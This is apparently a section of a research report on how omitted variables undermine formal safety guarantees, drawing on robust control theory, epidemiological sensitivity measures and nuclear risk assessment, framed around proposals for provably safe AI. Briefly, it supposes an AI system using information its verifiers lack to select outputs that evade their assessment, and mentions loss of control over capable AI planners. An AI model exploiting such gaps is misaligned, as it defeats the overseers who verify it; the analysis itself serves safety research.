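Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, connects the two kinds of cluelessness with two kinds of causation. A causal link is sensitive if small changes in the circumstances would break it, as with the delayed stranger and the child. It is insensitive if it holds in many circumstances, as when a switch turns on a lamp. Simple cluelessness usually involves sensitive links, and complex cluelessness insensitive ones. This gives some grounds for optimism, because researchers can study links that hold repeatedly. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for instance, investigated four possible side effects of bednets, including insecticide resistance, and judged none likely to outweigh the benefits. Friederich is less hopeful about projects without a track record. Research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight might reduce warming, or might increase it by weakening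 efforts to cut emissions.

### Why a safety bound is different

Greaves's symmetry argument concerns a choice between two acts, but a safety proof usually claims that the harm from one system stays below some limit. Suppose an omitted variable gives each of two gate rules a 5 per cent chance of causing a flood. These chances cancel when an engineer compares the rules, so she can choose between them on other grounds. But if she has certified that the chance of a flood is at most 1 per cent under each rule, both certifications are wrong.

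Symmetry does help if the specification limits only the harm that a system adds compared with some alternative, such as switching it off. A restriction like this is probably necessary. Friederich mentions an argument by Mogensen and MacAskill that a strict duty not to cause harm would forbid almost every action, because consequences reach so far. A specification that forbade any action with a harmful consequence, however distant, would have the same problem.

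With complex cluelessness, it can be easier to bound a risk than to compare two options. Suppose one rule includes publishing the planned releases and another does not. Warnings might get people off the low ground in time, or might persuade more families that it is safe to live there. Across all the probability functions the engineer considers reasonable, the chance of a death is between 1 and 4 per cent with warnings and between 2 and 3 per cent without. She cannot say which rule is better, but both pass if the limit is 5 per cent, and only the rule without warnings passes if it is 3.5 per cent.

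She can do this only because she has thought of both effects. An engineer who has never heard of the upstream operators has no reason to think their response will make one gate rule worse than another. This is simple cluelessness if we consider only her reasons. Yet the causal link may be insensitive, with the operators releasing more water every time her gate opens. Friederich allows for this mismatch, giving the example of a traveller at a fork who has no idea which road leads to the harbour, although one reliably does. Having no reason to expect harm is therefore poor evidence that an omitted variable is harmless.

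The symmetry also depends on who is reasoning. The people verifying an AI system might consider two of its outputs equally likely to cause harm, while the system itself has information that distinguishes them. If it uses that information to select outputs, the verifiers' equal probabilities no longer describe what it will do.

### The chaos objection and three answers

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that chaotic dynamics, among other things, might make an adequate world model impossible even in principle.

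One option is to include the model's own uncertainty in the proof, which keeps the guarantee valid but may leave it too weak to use. If errors double every two days, a model that starts with an uncertainty of one millionth has to allow for almost any weather after 40 days. The reservoir proof would still hold because it does not depend on a forecast, but a proof would fail for a rule that stored extra water because the model predicted a dry month. Reading the gauge at every step can keep errors in the water level from growing, within the limits of feedback control. But measured uncertainty about the weather does not account for a dam that is missing from the model.

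Dalrymple and colleagues give a more ambitious answer about dangerous plans. In many of the most worrying scenarios, people lose control of an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably. They infer that if AI systems can be that dangerous, the world must be predictable enough for people to build adequate models. This does limit one fear, because a system that cannot predict which small disturbance will cause a storm cannot plan to cause a storm that way.

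The inference is weaker for other dangers, because causing harm can require much less knowledge than ruling it out. A system can flood the town knowing only that a release of 4 overflows the channel, but to prove that the town will stay dry, the engineer has to cover every way it could flood. A planner can also watch what happens and adjust, while a proof has to cover the possibilities beforehand. Even if a capable system has an accurate model, people may be unable to read or check it, a problem that Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge for models of human behaviour. The argument also doesn't cover accidents such as the flooding at Fukushima, which nobody had to plan or predict for it to happen.

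Their remaining answer is that the objection applies to every safety method, since all of them rest on assumptions about the world. They argue that if no model is good enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nothing can ensure it. This seems right for a guarantee about outcomes. But it does not show that modelling will succeed, and a method that promises less may still be useful when a guarantee fails. Testing, for example, can still reveal some dangerous behaviour.

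Methods also differ in how much prediction they require. Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications that hold in all possible worlds, and so need no world model, at the top of their scale. An engineer could prove from the controller's program alone that it never commands a release above 3, whatever the weather. She would still need to know that the gate obeys the command and that the channel can carry 3. Those are beliefs about the world, but she can check them by inspecting the gate and measuring the channel, without forecasting next month's rain.

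## How much unmodelled behaviour can a guarantee tolerate?

No gate releases exactly what its controller commands. The motor takes time to start, the metal bends, and the flow depends on the water pressure. Control engineers have this problem with every plant, their term for the machine being controlled. They usually prove that the controller will work as long as the part their model leaves out is not too large, without trying to describe that part in full.

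They usually prove stability, which means that a limited disturbance can produce only a limited response. Feedback can undermine this, because a system's output then affects its input, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If each trip round the loop halves the sound, a sound of size 1 comes back as 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. If each trip makes the sound 10 per cent louder, it grows into a howl.

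### The small-gain theorem

Lecture slides from Lund University's engineering faculty (LTH) define a system's gain as its largest amplification from input to output. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, used gain in a theory of feedback that does not assume systems are linear or stay the same over time. The best-known result is the small-gain theorem. In the version given by Griggs, Anderson and colleagues (2007), a loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is less than one.

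To sketch the proof, let the gains be g₁ and g₂, and let a disturbance d enter at the first system's input. Write ‖x‖ for the size of a signal x up to some moment, for example the square root of its total squared value.

1. The first system's input e is d plus whatever comes back round the loop.
2. What comes back has a size of at most g₁g₂‖e‖.
3. So ‖e‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + g₁g₂‖e‖.
4. If g₁g₂ is less than 1, then ‖e‖ ≤ ‖d‖/(1 − g₁g₂).

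The same bound holds at every moment, so e cannot grow without limit. If the product is 0.5, e is at most twice the size of d, and if it is 0.9, e is at most ten times the size of d.

The proof uses only the gains of the two systems, not their equations, but it doesn't account for whether the returning signal adds to the disturbance or opposes it. Most controllers work by opposing disturbances, often strongly, so the product of the controller's gain and the plant's can be well above one in a loop that works perfectly. Griggs and colleagues note that the theorem often can't be used to determine whether a loop is stable, because the systems don't fit its assumptions. Engineers therefore tend to apply it differently, treating everything they know as one system and everything they don't know as the other.

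### Bounding what the model leaves out

Engineers call the behaviour over time that their model omits unmodelled dynamics. A common way to represent it is

true plant = P · (1 + W · Δ).

P is the model, Δ is an unknown but stable block with a gain of at most 1, and the weight W limits the relative error at each frequency. Models are usually less accurate for faster signals. If the model ignores a delay of up to 0.1 seconds, the relative error is at most 0.1 for a sine wave of 1 radian per second (about one cycle every six seconds). At 10 radians per second it can reach 0.96, and for faster signals it can reach 2.

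Now let C be the controller. In the modelled loop, the response of the plant's output to a command is T = PC/(1 + PC). The condition for stability follows in three steps:

1. Let q be the output of Δ, which adds to the modelled plant's output.
2. The controller reacts to q, and the modelled plant's output changes by −T · q. The weight W turns this into −W · T · q, which is the input to Δ.
3. So Δ is in a loop with a known system, −W · T. The gain of Δ is at most 1, so by the small-gain theorem the loop is stable if |W · T| is less than 1 at every frequency.

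This is the robust stability condition. If T peaks at 1.25, the controller tolerates any relative error below 1/1.25, or 0.8, at every frequency. It can tolerate more where T is smaller. With the unknown delay, T can be 1.25 at 5 radians per second, because the error there is at most about 0.5. At frequencies where the error can reach 2, T has to be below 0.5. A controller that meets the condition therefore responds only weakly to signals too fast for its model to describe accurately.

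The condition is also necessary, because if |W · T| reaches 1 at some frequency, at least one permitted Δ makes the loop unstable. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves that a modified small-gain condition is both necessary and sufficient for certain nonlinear and time-varying plants. Any excess caution comes from choosing a W that permits errors the real plant could never produce.

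Stability does not guarantee safety, however, so a safety proof must bound how far the level can go as well as show that it settles. Suppose that, under the previous section's rule of releasing 40 per cent of the current level, the gate always releases a fraction δ less than commanded. T peaks at 1 for this rule, so the loop is stable for any δ below 1. With an inflow of 3, the level settles at 3/(0.4 · (1 − δ)). That is 15 when δ is 0.5, and the level stays at or below 10 only if δ is at most 0.25. Upstream operators who respond to each release with extra inflow equal to k times the release have the same effect as a shortfall of k.

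### Optimal controllers without a margin

In the 1970s, engineers knew that one kind of controller, the linear-quadratic regulator, tolerates some modelling error automatically. It minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. If it can measure the plant's full state, it always tolerates an error of at least a factor of two in the plant's gain. Usually the sensors are noisy and measure only part of the state, so engineers add a filter that uses the model to estimate the rest. The combination is called an LQG controller, and it is optimal when the model is right and the noise is Gaussian.

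Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins these controllers guarantee. His abstract reads, in full, "There are none."

He proved this with a plant that has only two state variables. Let m be the plant's true gain divided by the gain in the model, so that m is 1 if the model is right. The loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

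Here q is the weight on errors relative to control effort, and σ is the strength of the noise driving the plant. If both are 1, df is about 17.9, and the loop becomes unstable when the true gain is 6 per cent higher than the model's. If both are 1,000, a gain 0.09 per cent higher is enough to make the loop unstable. Increasing q and σ can make the margin arbitrarily small, although engineers had often thought such changes made a design less sensitive. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each LQG controller individually.

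The result matters for omitted variables because LQG design already allows for uncertainty, as random noise. This noise comes from outside the loop and does not respond to the controller, whereas an error in the plant's gain changes the response to every command. An engineer who treats everything she has left out as noise is therefore not protected against an omitted variable that reacts to what her system does.

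### Adaptive controllers that drift into instability

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters as it runs, which should help when the model is poor. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved several adaptive algorithms stable. The proofs assumed an upper limit on the plant's complexity and exact knowledge of how sharply its response falls off for fast signals. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed what can happen when these assumptions fail.

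In their main simulations, the algorithm was designed for a plant like 2/(s + 1), where s stands for iω when the input is a sine wave of frequency ω. The actual plant was

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The second factor is the unmodelled part. It has no effect on constant signals, and its transients die out about 15 times as fast as those of the modelled part. The controller's output was kᵣ times the command plus k_y times the plant's output. The controller started with kᵣ = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65 and adjusted both to make the plant behave like a chosen reference model.

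If the controller had kept its starting values, the unmodelled part would have been harmless. T would have peaked at about 0.57, and the relative error is never more than about 1.16, so their product would have stayed below 0.67. With adaptation switched on, the results were:

| Command | Disturbance at the output | Seconds plotted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | 20 | Unstable |
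| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | 20 | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | 72 | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | 560 | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3 | 1,120 | Output settles for a long time, then becomes unstable |

Rohrs and colleagues traced the failures to the adjustment rule, which changes each parameter at a rate equal to the current error times a measured signal. If both contain the same sine wave, their product contains sin² ωt, which averages ½. The parameter then keeps growing even though neither signal does, so the adjustment mechanism has infinite gain and no small-gain argument can apply to it. Making k_y more negative would do no harm in the modelled plant, but the actual plant's loop becomes unstable once k_y falls below about −17.

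The system becomes unstable faster at 16.1 radians per second, because the plant's output lags its input by half a cycle and the controller's corrections reinforce the error. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, so halving that disturbance makes the system last four times as long.

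In a reply printed in the journal, Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, argued that infinite gain was only part of the explanation. A constant command provides enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so they could drift together along a line of equally good values. A command that varies slowly and strongly enough would determine both, and a controller could stop adapting when its data were uninformative. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that richer commands help, but warned that the modelling error a controller could then tolerate might be extremely small. They advised using these algorithms only with a safeguard, such as a stable backup controller.

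Later researchers repaired the algorithms by limiting how far the parameters can move. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues do this for linear plants whose full state can be measured. The original stability proofs were valid, but they relied on an assumption about the plant's structure that no physical plant satisfies exactly.

### Using knowledge of where the errors are

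A plant often has several separate sources of error, such as a motor and a gauge. Treating them as one large unknown block can be far too cautious, because the block then includes connections between the motor and the gauge that do not exist. Doyle (1985), in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, reviews methods that avoid this by using the structured singular value, written μ. Let the matrix M describe the known part of the loop at one frequency. Then

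μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest permitted Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0).

When the determinant is zero, a signal can sustain itself around the loop. For errors of size at most 1, the loop is robustly stable when μ(M) is below 1 at every frequency.

For example, let M have the rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5). Each error feeds back to itself with strength 0.5. The second error also affects the first one's input with strength 10, but the first does not affect the second's input. If the errors are separate, with sizes δ₁ and δ₂, the determinant is (1 − 0.5δ₁)(1 − 0.5δ₂). It reaches zero only when δ₁ or δ₂ is 2, so μ is 0.5 and the loop tolerates any errors smaller than 2. If the engineer ignores the structure, she has to use M's largest gain, about 10, and the tolerance falls to about 0.1.

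The twentyfold improvement depends entirely on the errors being separate. An unknown link from the first back to the second would complete an unstable loop with a strength of only 0.1. Analysts at Fukushima made a similar assumption about the plant's generators.

Doyle and Packard (1991), in *Review of LFTs, LMIs, and μ*, describe a common framework for robust stability and robust performance. In this framework, engineers can represent a performance requirement that matters for safety, such as a limit on how strongly a disturbance affects the water level, as an additional fictitious error block.

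### What the bound requires

This approach is very attractive for someone building a world model because she only has to bound the omitted part, not describe it. The same W can cover a delay, bending metal and effects nobody has thought of, provided their combined size stays within it. The proof covers every way the omitted part might behave within that bound, including the most damaging.

But the omitted part has to connect to the model where the engineer expects. An error block between the gate's command and its release covers a slow motor. It doesn't cover upstream operators who react to releases unless she adds a second block from the release to the inflow, which requires her to suspect that they react. It also doesn't cover harm to the town, which isn't a signal in the loop.

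To choose W, engineers typically feed sine waves of various frequencies into the plant, measure the responses, repeat the experiment and pick a W that covers the largest deviation from the model. If W is too small, the theorem's guarantee may not hold, and the theorem provides no way to check this. Measurements made in summer are of little use for predicting how a gate full of ice will behave. Even under constant conditions, how far the largest deviation seen so far can be trusted as a bound is a statistical question.

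Finally, the gain has to be finite, which rules out more than the adaptive controllers that Rohrs and colleagues studied. Suppose the operators of an upstream dam empty it in response to any release, however small. The ratio of response to release then has no upper limit. The usual remedy is to bound the response by a constant a plus g times the release, and to treat a as an outside disturbance. The loop can then be stable, but a surge of size a may still flood the reservoir.

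### Can anyone bound how people respond?

Dalrymple and colleagues suggested representing human behaviour as a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities. A small-gain argument would require only a limit on how strongly people respond to the system, though whether such a limit exists depends on what would impose it.

Physical capacity sets the most reliable limits. If the upstream dam's outlets can carry at most 2 units per step, its operators cannot add more than that, whether they are careless, frightened or hostile. Enforced rules can have a similar effect, as when a stock exchange halts trading after a large fall in prices.

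A limit estimated from past behaviour is much weaker. Suppose a trading program's sales lead other traders to sell, and each share sold prompts the sale of another 0.5. By the same sum as for the microphone, selling one share leads to 2 shares sold in total. At 0.9 the total is 10, and at 1 it has no limit. An estimate of 0.8, give or take 0.2, therefore covers anything from mild amplification to a crash. Traders probably also respond more strongly in a panic than on the ordinary days that make up most of the records.

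People who learn are even harder to account for, like the motorists who grow bolder around self-driving cars, or residents who may put up with a noisy gate for years before they go to court. In both cases a small, steady signal eventually produces a large response, as a small disturbance did in the simulations of Rohrs and colleagues. A trial that ended before people's behaviour changed would have measured a low gain, just as someone watching the adaptive controller's output could have thought it had settled.

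So such a bound seems achievable for people and institutions when something other than their own habits limits what they can do. Without that limit, the small-gain theorem still identifies the quantity that matters, but the engineer has no sound way to obtain it.

### Learned controllers

Engineers increasingly use neural networks as controllers or as models of the plant. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) notes that deciding whether a control loop with such a network is asymptotically stable is NP-hard even when the network has a single neuron, so an efficient method that works in every case is unlikely to exist.

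Many researchers therefore settle for sufficient but not necessary conditions based on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a difference between two inputs. This constant serves as the network's gain. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) gives a small-gain test that uses an upper bound on the constant. Once the bound is known, the size of the main calculation does not depend on the number of layers. *Neural-ESO* (2026) derives similar inequalities for a controller that combines a network with a disturbance estimator.

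Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, explicitly included an unknown block in the control loop of a simulated pendulum, which a motor with limited torque has to balance upright. The block could add or subtract up to 25 per cent of the commanded torque, in any pattern over time. They trained a neural network controller on the worst cases they could find, then used a verification program to certify a set of starting angles and speeds from which the loop is robustly stable. The certified area was 8.1, compared with 0.80 for an older method that replaces the pendulum's nonlinear equations with looser bounds. The new method took 115 minutes and the older one about two seconds.

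This is an advance in how much a proof can cover, but Junnarkar and colleagues chose the 25 per cent as an input. For a real motor, somebody would have to measure it. Their certificate applies to a pendulum whose motion is calculated in steps of 0.01 seconds, so the bound would also have to cover any difference between those steps and continuous motion.

Some errors are easier to bound because they lie inside the software. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) replaces a slow controller with a network that imitates it. The original controller is designed to withstand small errors in its own commands, so the safety guarantee still holds if the network's commands differ from the original's by no more than that tolerance. Engineers can check this directly because they have both programs.

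*Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) allows a neural-network controller to be updated during operation only if the update meets a condition on its gain, a kind of check that the early adaptive algorithms lacked. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for an adaptive controller when the unmodelled part is at most δ · (1 + ‖Y‖ + ‖U‖), where Y and U are recent outputs and commands and δ is small enough. If the model is a neural network, its approximation error counts towards δ. A larger network may reduce that error, but it can also reduce the largest δ for which the proof holds, so a more accurate model does not necessarily leave more room for other unmodelled behaviour. How the two effects balance is still an open question.

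## How can the risk from omitted variables be given a number?

Statisticians can start from a conclusion and calculate how strong an omitted variable would have to be to overturn it. They can then ask whether anything that strong is likely to exist. They work backwards in this way because nobody can measure a variable they haven't thought of, whereas a control engineer can feed signals into a machine and measure how far it departs from her model.

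### Smoking and the hidden cause

By the 1950s, studies had found that smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might not be the cause, and that some feature of people's constitution might make them more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Such a feature is called a confounder. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted in 2009), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues worked out what properties a confounder would need in order to explain the difference in cancer rates.

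Suppose smoking has no effect and the feature is either present or absent. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have it and p₀ the share of non-smokers. Let r₁ be the risk of cancer with the feature and r₀ the risk without it. The relative risk of smokers is then

RR = [r₁p₁ + r₀(1 − p₁)] / [r₁p₀ + r₀(1 − p₀)].

The relative risk is largest when r₀ is zero, so that only people with the feature get cancer, and it then equals p₁/p₀. The feature must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to produce a relative risk of 9. If more than one non-smoker in nine has the feature, it cannot explain the data, because more than 100 per cent of smokers would need to have it.

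*Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) recounts that heavy smokers' relative risk of lung cancer was about 60. Cornfield and colleagues argued that nobody could suggest a feature so strongly linked to smoking and that the odds of finding one seemed very small. The algebra did not rule out such a feature, and they also relied on other evidence, including animal experiments.

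### The E-value

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, extended the argument to hidden variables with any number of levels, and to several hidden variables taken together. They describe a hidden variable's strength with two numbers. One, a, is the largest factor by which any level of the variable is more common among exposed people than among unexposed people. The other, b, is the largest factor by which the variable can change the risk. Then

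true relative risk ≥ observed relative risk ÷ [ab/(a + b − 1)].

To find the strength that would explain away the whole association, set the true relative risk to 1 and both a and b to x. This gives x²/(2x − 1) = RR, or x² − 2RR · x + RR = 0, and the relevant solution is

E = RR + √(RR · (RR − 1)).

VanderWeele and Ding named this the E-value in 2017. For a relative risk of 2, it is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A hidden variable with a weaker link on one side needs a stronger one on the other, so if a is 2.5, b must be at least 6. For smokers' ninefold risk, the E-value is about 17.5.

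A weaker variable can still change a study's conclusion. In one of Ding and VanderWeele's examples, the observed relative risk is 2.1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 3.1. If a is 2.5 and b is 3.5, the true relative risk could be as low as 1.2. The interval then runs from 0.8 to 1.77, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

They explain that "without assumptions" applies to the inequality. Any further claim that a and b are no larger than some value is an assumption, and it may be wrong.

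A hidden variable can also mask a real effect, which is often the safety engineer's concern. Swapping the exposed and unexposed groups turns the formula into an upper bound: the true relative risk is at most the observed one times ab/(a + b − 1). If high inflows to the reservoir are as common after releases as at other times, the observed relative risk is 1, and a hidden variable with a and b both equal to 2 could be masking a true relative risk of 1.33. To mask a doubling, both would have to be about 3.41. In the irrigation records described earlier, the weather determined every release, so a had no upper limit and the effect disappeared completely.

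### The robustness value

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett proposed a similar measure for linear regression in 2020, the robustness value. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* lists it with the E-value as one of two common statistics for this purpose. It is based on the variation in the cause and the outcome that the measured variables leave unexplained. The robustness value is the share of this variation, the same for both, that an omitted variable would have to explain to bring the estimated effect to zero. Let t be the estimate divided by its standard error, and d the number of observations minus the number of coefficients estimated. With f² = t²/d,

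RV = ½ · (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

Suppose an engineer estimates how much the inflow rises with each unit of release. Her estimate is five times its standard error and d is 500, so f² is 0.05 and RV is 0.2. An omitted variable that explains less than 20 per cent of the remaining variation in both releases and inflows cannot account for the whole estimate.

Cinelli and Hazlett judge whether 20 per cent is a lot by comparing the omitted variable with measured ones. If rainfall is the strongest measured variable and explains 5 per cent on each side, an omitted variable would have to explain four times as much as rainfall does.

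### What critics say about these measures

Anyone can calculate an E-value from a published relative risk without considering what the hidden variable might be. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) discusses a review of 87 articles that used E-values. Only 34 named a specific possible confounder, and 33 gave an E-value for the estimate but not for its confidence interval. At least a quarter of the articles that judged confounding unlikely to matter had an E-value of 1 for the confidence interval, which means the interval already included no effect. Researchers may also report E-values mainly when the values are large.

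VanderWeele and Mathur answer that these problems call for better guidelines. In a comparison sample of 69 papers, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding. They have never offered a cut-off for a large E-value, because what counts as large depends on the exposure, the outcome and the variables already adjusted for. They concede that even a large E-value is little evidence of causation when there are several unmeasured confounders. They ask researchers to name possible confounders and compare the E-value with measured associations.

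The question is much easier to settle when a specific omitted variable is named. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) considers the finding that formula-fed babies are more likely to develop type 2 diabetes later, with an odds ratio of about 1.6. Mothers' own diabetes might explain this, since it is linked both to their children's diabetes and to difficulty breastfeeding. By a rough bound, it could do so only if the risk of diabetes were at least 1.35 times as high among mothers who did not breastfeed, and a review had put the figure at about 1.36. But the rough bound allows for diabetes to be extremely common. If fewer than 30 per cent of the mothers who breastfed have diabetes, the link between diabetes and not breastfeeding would need an odds ratio of 5.7, and the review's figure corresponds to only about 1.6. Three of the studies had measured parents' diabetes, and adjusting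 for it and other variables made little difference.

Comparisons with measured variables are much less helpful when the omitted variable is of a different kind. Rainfall's influence on the inflow doesn't limit how much an upstream dam can change it, because the dam can release a surge on a dry day. Cinelli and Hazlett intend the comparison for cases where the researcher has reason to think that a measured variable is among the most important. That assumption may be reasonable for a disease with well-studied causes, but it is much harder to defend for a new machine in an unfamiliar setting.

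Explained variation is also a poor guide to the worst case. If the inflow is spread evenly between 0 and 3, except that a dam releases 5 once in 10,000 steps, these surges account for less than 0.2 per cent of the inflow's variation, but a single surge can still flood the reservoir.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A proof gives the probability of an accident on the assumption that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the case in which it isn't. If X is the accident and A is the statement that the argument is sound,

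P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | ¬A) · P(¬A).

Suppose a proof puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that its model omits something that matters, and in that case the risk is one in a hundred. The total is

10⁻⁹ · 0.999 + 10⁻² · 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the proved figure. Nearly all of it comes from outside the model. A stronger proof about the same model would barely change the total, whereas halving the chance of an omission would nearly halve it. The three-line reservoir proof makes P(X | A) zero, so all the remaining risk is in the other term.

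*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist speaking about the Large Hadron Collider mentioned probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics must be vastly greater than that.

Ord and colleagues divide flaws into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. A computer that checks every step of a proof mainly reduces errors of calculation, whereas omitting a variable is usually an error of modelling. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

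A flaw in a safety argument does not always mean that disaster is likely. The safety case for another collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, relied partly on the Earth's survival so far. In 2005, after the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this reasoning was flawed because observers can only exist on surviving planets, however rare those are. Their corrected analysis put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original bound.

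Ord and colleagues say that if an argument puts a risk at one in a billion and is unsound, it is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because practically any other value is higher. They accept that some chance of a flaw will always remain, but add that an independent argument for the same conclusion reduces it. Two proofs about the reservoir that share a world model are not independent in this sense, because both will omit the same dam.

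### A chance of error at every step

Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar adjustment with their bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ for a guarantee over n steps. In effect, they set P(X | ¬A) to 1 by treating every error in the model as a possible accident. If ε is 0.0001 and n is 10,000, the bound is about 0.37, so even a small error rate can leave a weak guarantee over many steps.

They describe ε as the probability that the model is wrong "per step", which can be read in more than one way. The formula follows if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right at every earlier step, because multiplying n such chances of being right gives at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. It does not follow if ε only limits each step's chance of error considered separately. Suppose the upstream operators will empty their dam exactly once in the next 10,000 steps, at a moment nobody can predict. The chance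 that it happens at any given step is one in 10,000, but the model is certain to be wrong at some point. From the separate chances alone, the engineer can conclude only that the model is right at every step with probability at least 1 − nε, which here is zero.

The limit also has to hold in the situations the controller creates, which may be exactly those where the model is wrong, as in Aguilar Martín's board game.

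An omission that persists is a single error shared by every step. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a dam is missing from the maps, and that such a dam would release a surge in 1 per cent of steps. The chance of a surge in the next step is again 0.0001. But if the dam exists, it will almost certainly release a surge at some point in 10,000 steps, so the model's chance of being right throughout is about 99 per cent, the chance that no dam is missing. The bound of 0.37 is valid but far too pessimistic, and the engineer would do better to use Ord and colleagues' formula with a single chance of omission for the whole period.

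Persistent omissions are more dangerous when many systems use the same model. If 100 reservoirs each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal omission, one will fail on average. If they all depend on one model with the same 1 per cent chance, the average doesn't change, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 fail.

### Decision rules that distrust the model

Economists have studied how to choose when every available model may be wrong. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, provide axioms for a rule that Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent had proposed. The decision-maker has a set Q of models that she can defend on scientific grounds. She also considers every other probability distribution p, but the further p is from Q, the less it affects her choice. The value of an act f is

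V(f) = min over p of [E_p(u(f)) + λ · min over q in Q of R(p‖q)].

Here E_p(u(f)) is the expected utility of f if p is right, and the relative entropy R(p‖q) measures how far p departs from q. The number λ reflects how much the decision maker trusts her models. If λ is infinite, she considers only the models in Q and judges each act by the worst of them. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) compares distrust of the whole set Q with Savage's distinction between small and grand worlds.

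Suppose the engineer's only model gives a flood a probability of 0.001, and her utility is −100 if there is a flood and 0 if there isn't. Her expected utility is −0.1. With λ at 20, V is about −2.75, because the distribution that minimises the expression gives a flood a probability of about 13 per cent. She would therefore give up as much as 2.75 units of utility to make floods impossible, compared with 0.1 if she maximised expected utility under her model.

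But if her model gives a flood a probability of exactly zero, V is 0 whatever the value of λ. Relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome to which the model gives zero, so the rule excludes all such distributions. The engineer is in this position when her proof depends on a dam that her model omits. The general version of the rule permits other measures of distance, and some would give such distributions a finite penalty. She would still have to include the flood among the possible outcomes and give it a utility, which she can't do for a harm she hasn't thought of. Her choice of λ also reflects her attitude, so the rule can make her more cautious but doesn't measure how likely an omission is.

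### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers use the term completeness uncertainty for the possibility that a risk assessment has left out something important. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, NUREG-1855, separates it from uncertainty about a model's parameters and about its assumptions. Analysts may know about an omission, such as a hazard they chose not to model, or they may be unaware of it.

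When analysts know about an omitted variable, they can extend the model to include it or calculate an upper limit on the risk it could add. Suppose an aircraft has a one in ten million chance of hitting a certain type of nuclear plant each year. Even if every crash caused a meltdown, leaving crashes out of the model would understate the annual risk of a meltdown by at most one in ten million. TEPCO could have tried a similar calculation for flooding at Fukushima. It would have needed a probability for a large wave, but it could have assumed that any such wave would disable all the generators.

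No comparable calculation exists for omissions that nobody has noticed. Regulators deal with these by requiring safety margins and several layers of protection, which can help against causes the analysis missed. They treat the calculated risk as one consideration among several, which seems wise because the calculation may leave out much of the true risk.

### Where the numbers could come from

One way to estimate this risk is to look at how often similar arguments have been flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of them if all received the scrutiny given to papers in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so this is a lower limit on the rate of serious errors. They also cite a safety argument for the Brookhaven collider that needed about 30 steps. With a one in 10,000 chance of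 error in each step, the whole argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. These figures suggest that one in a thousand is an optimistic value for P(¬A), although they concern published science, and world models for AI systems may be more or less reliable.

The engineer can also estimate the risk from the model's past performance. If the gauge has stayed within the predicted range for 1,000 independent steps, she can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 0.003. To show that it is below 0.0001, she needs about 30,000 steps without an error, and even that supports a guarantee of only 0.37 that the next 10,000 steps will be free of errors. Raising the guarantee to 0.99 takes an error rate of about one in a million, and therefore about three million steps without an error. The observed steps must also resemble future ones, and they can fail to do so if the model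 persistently omits something, such as a dam that has not yet opened. Estimates of undiscovered hazards might help, but they too depend on how the search was done.

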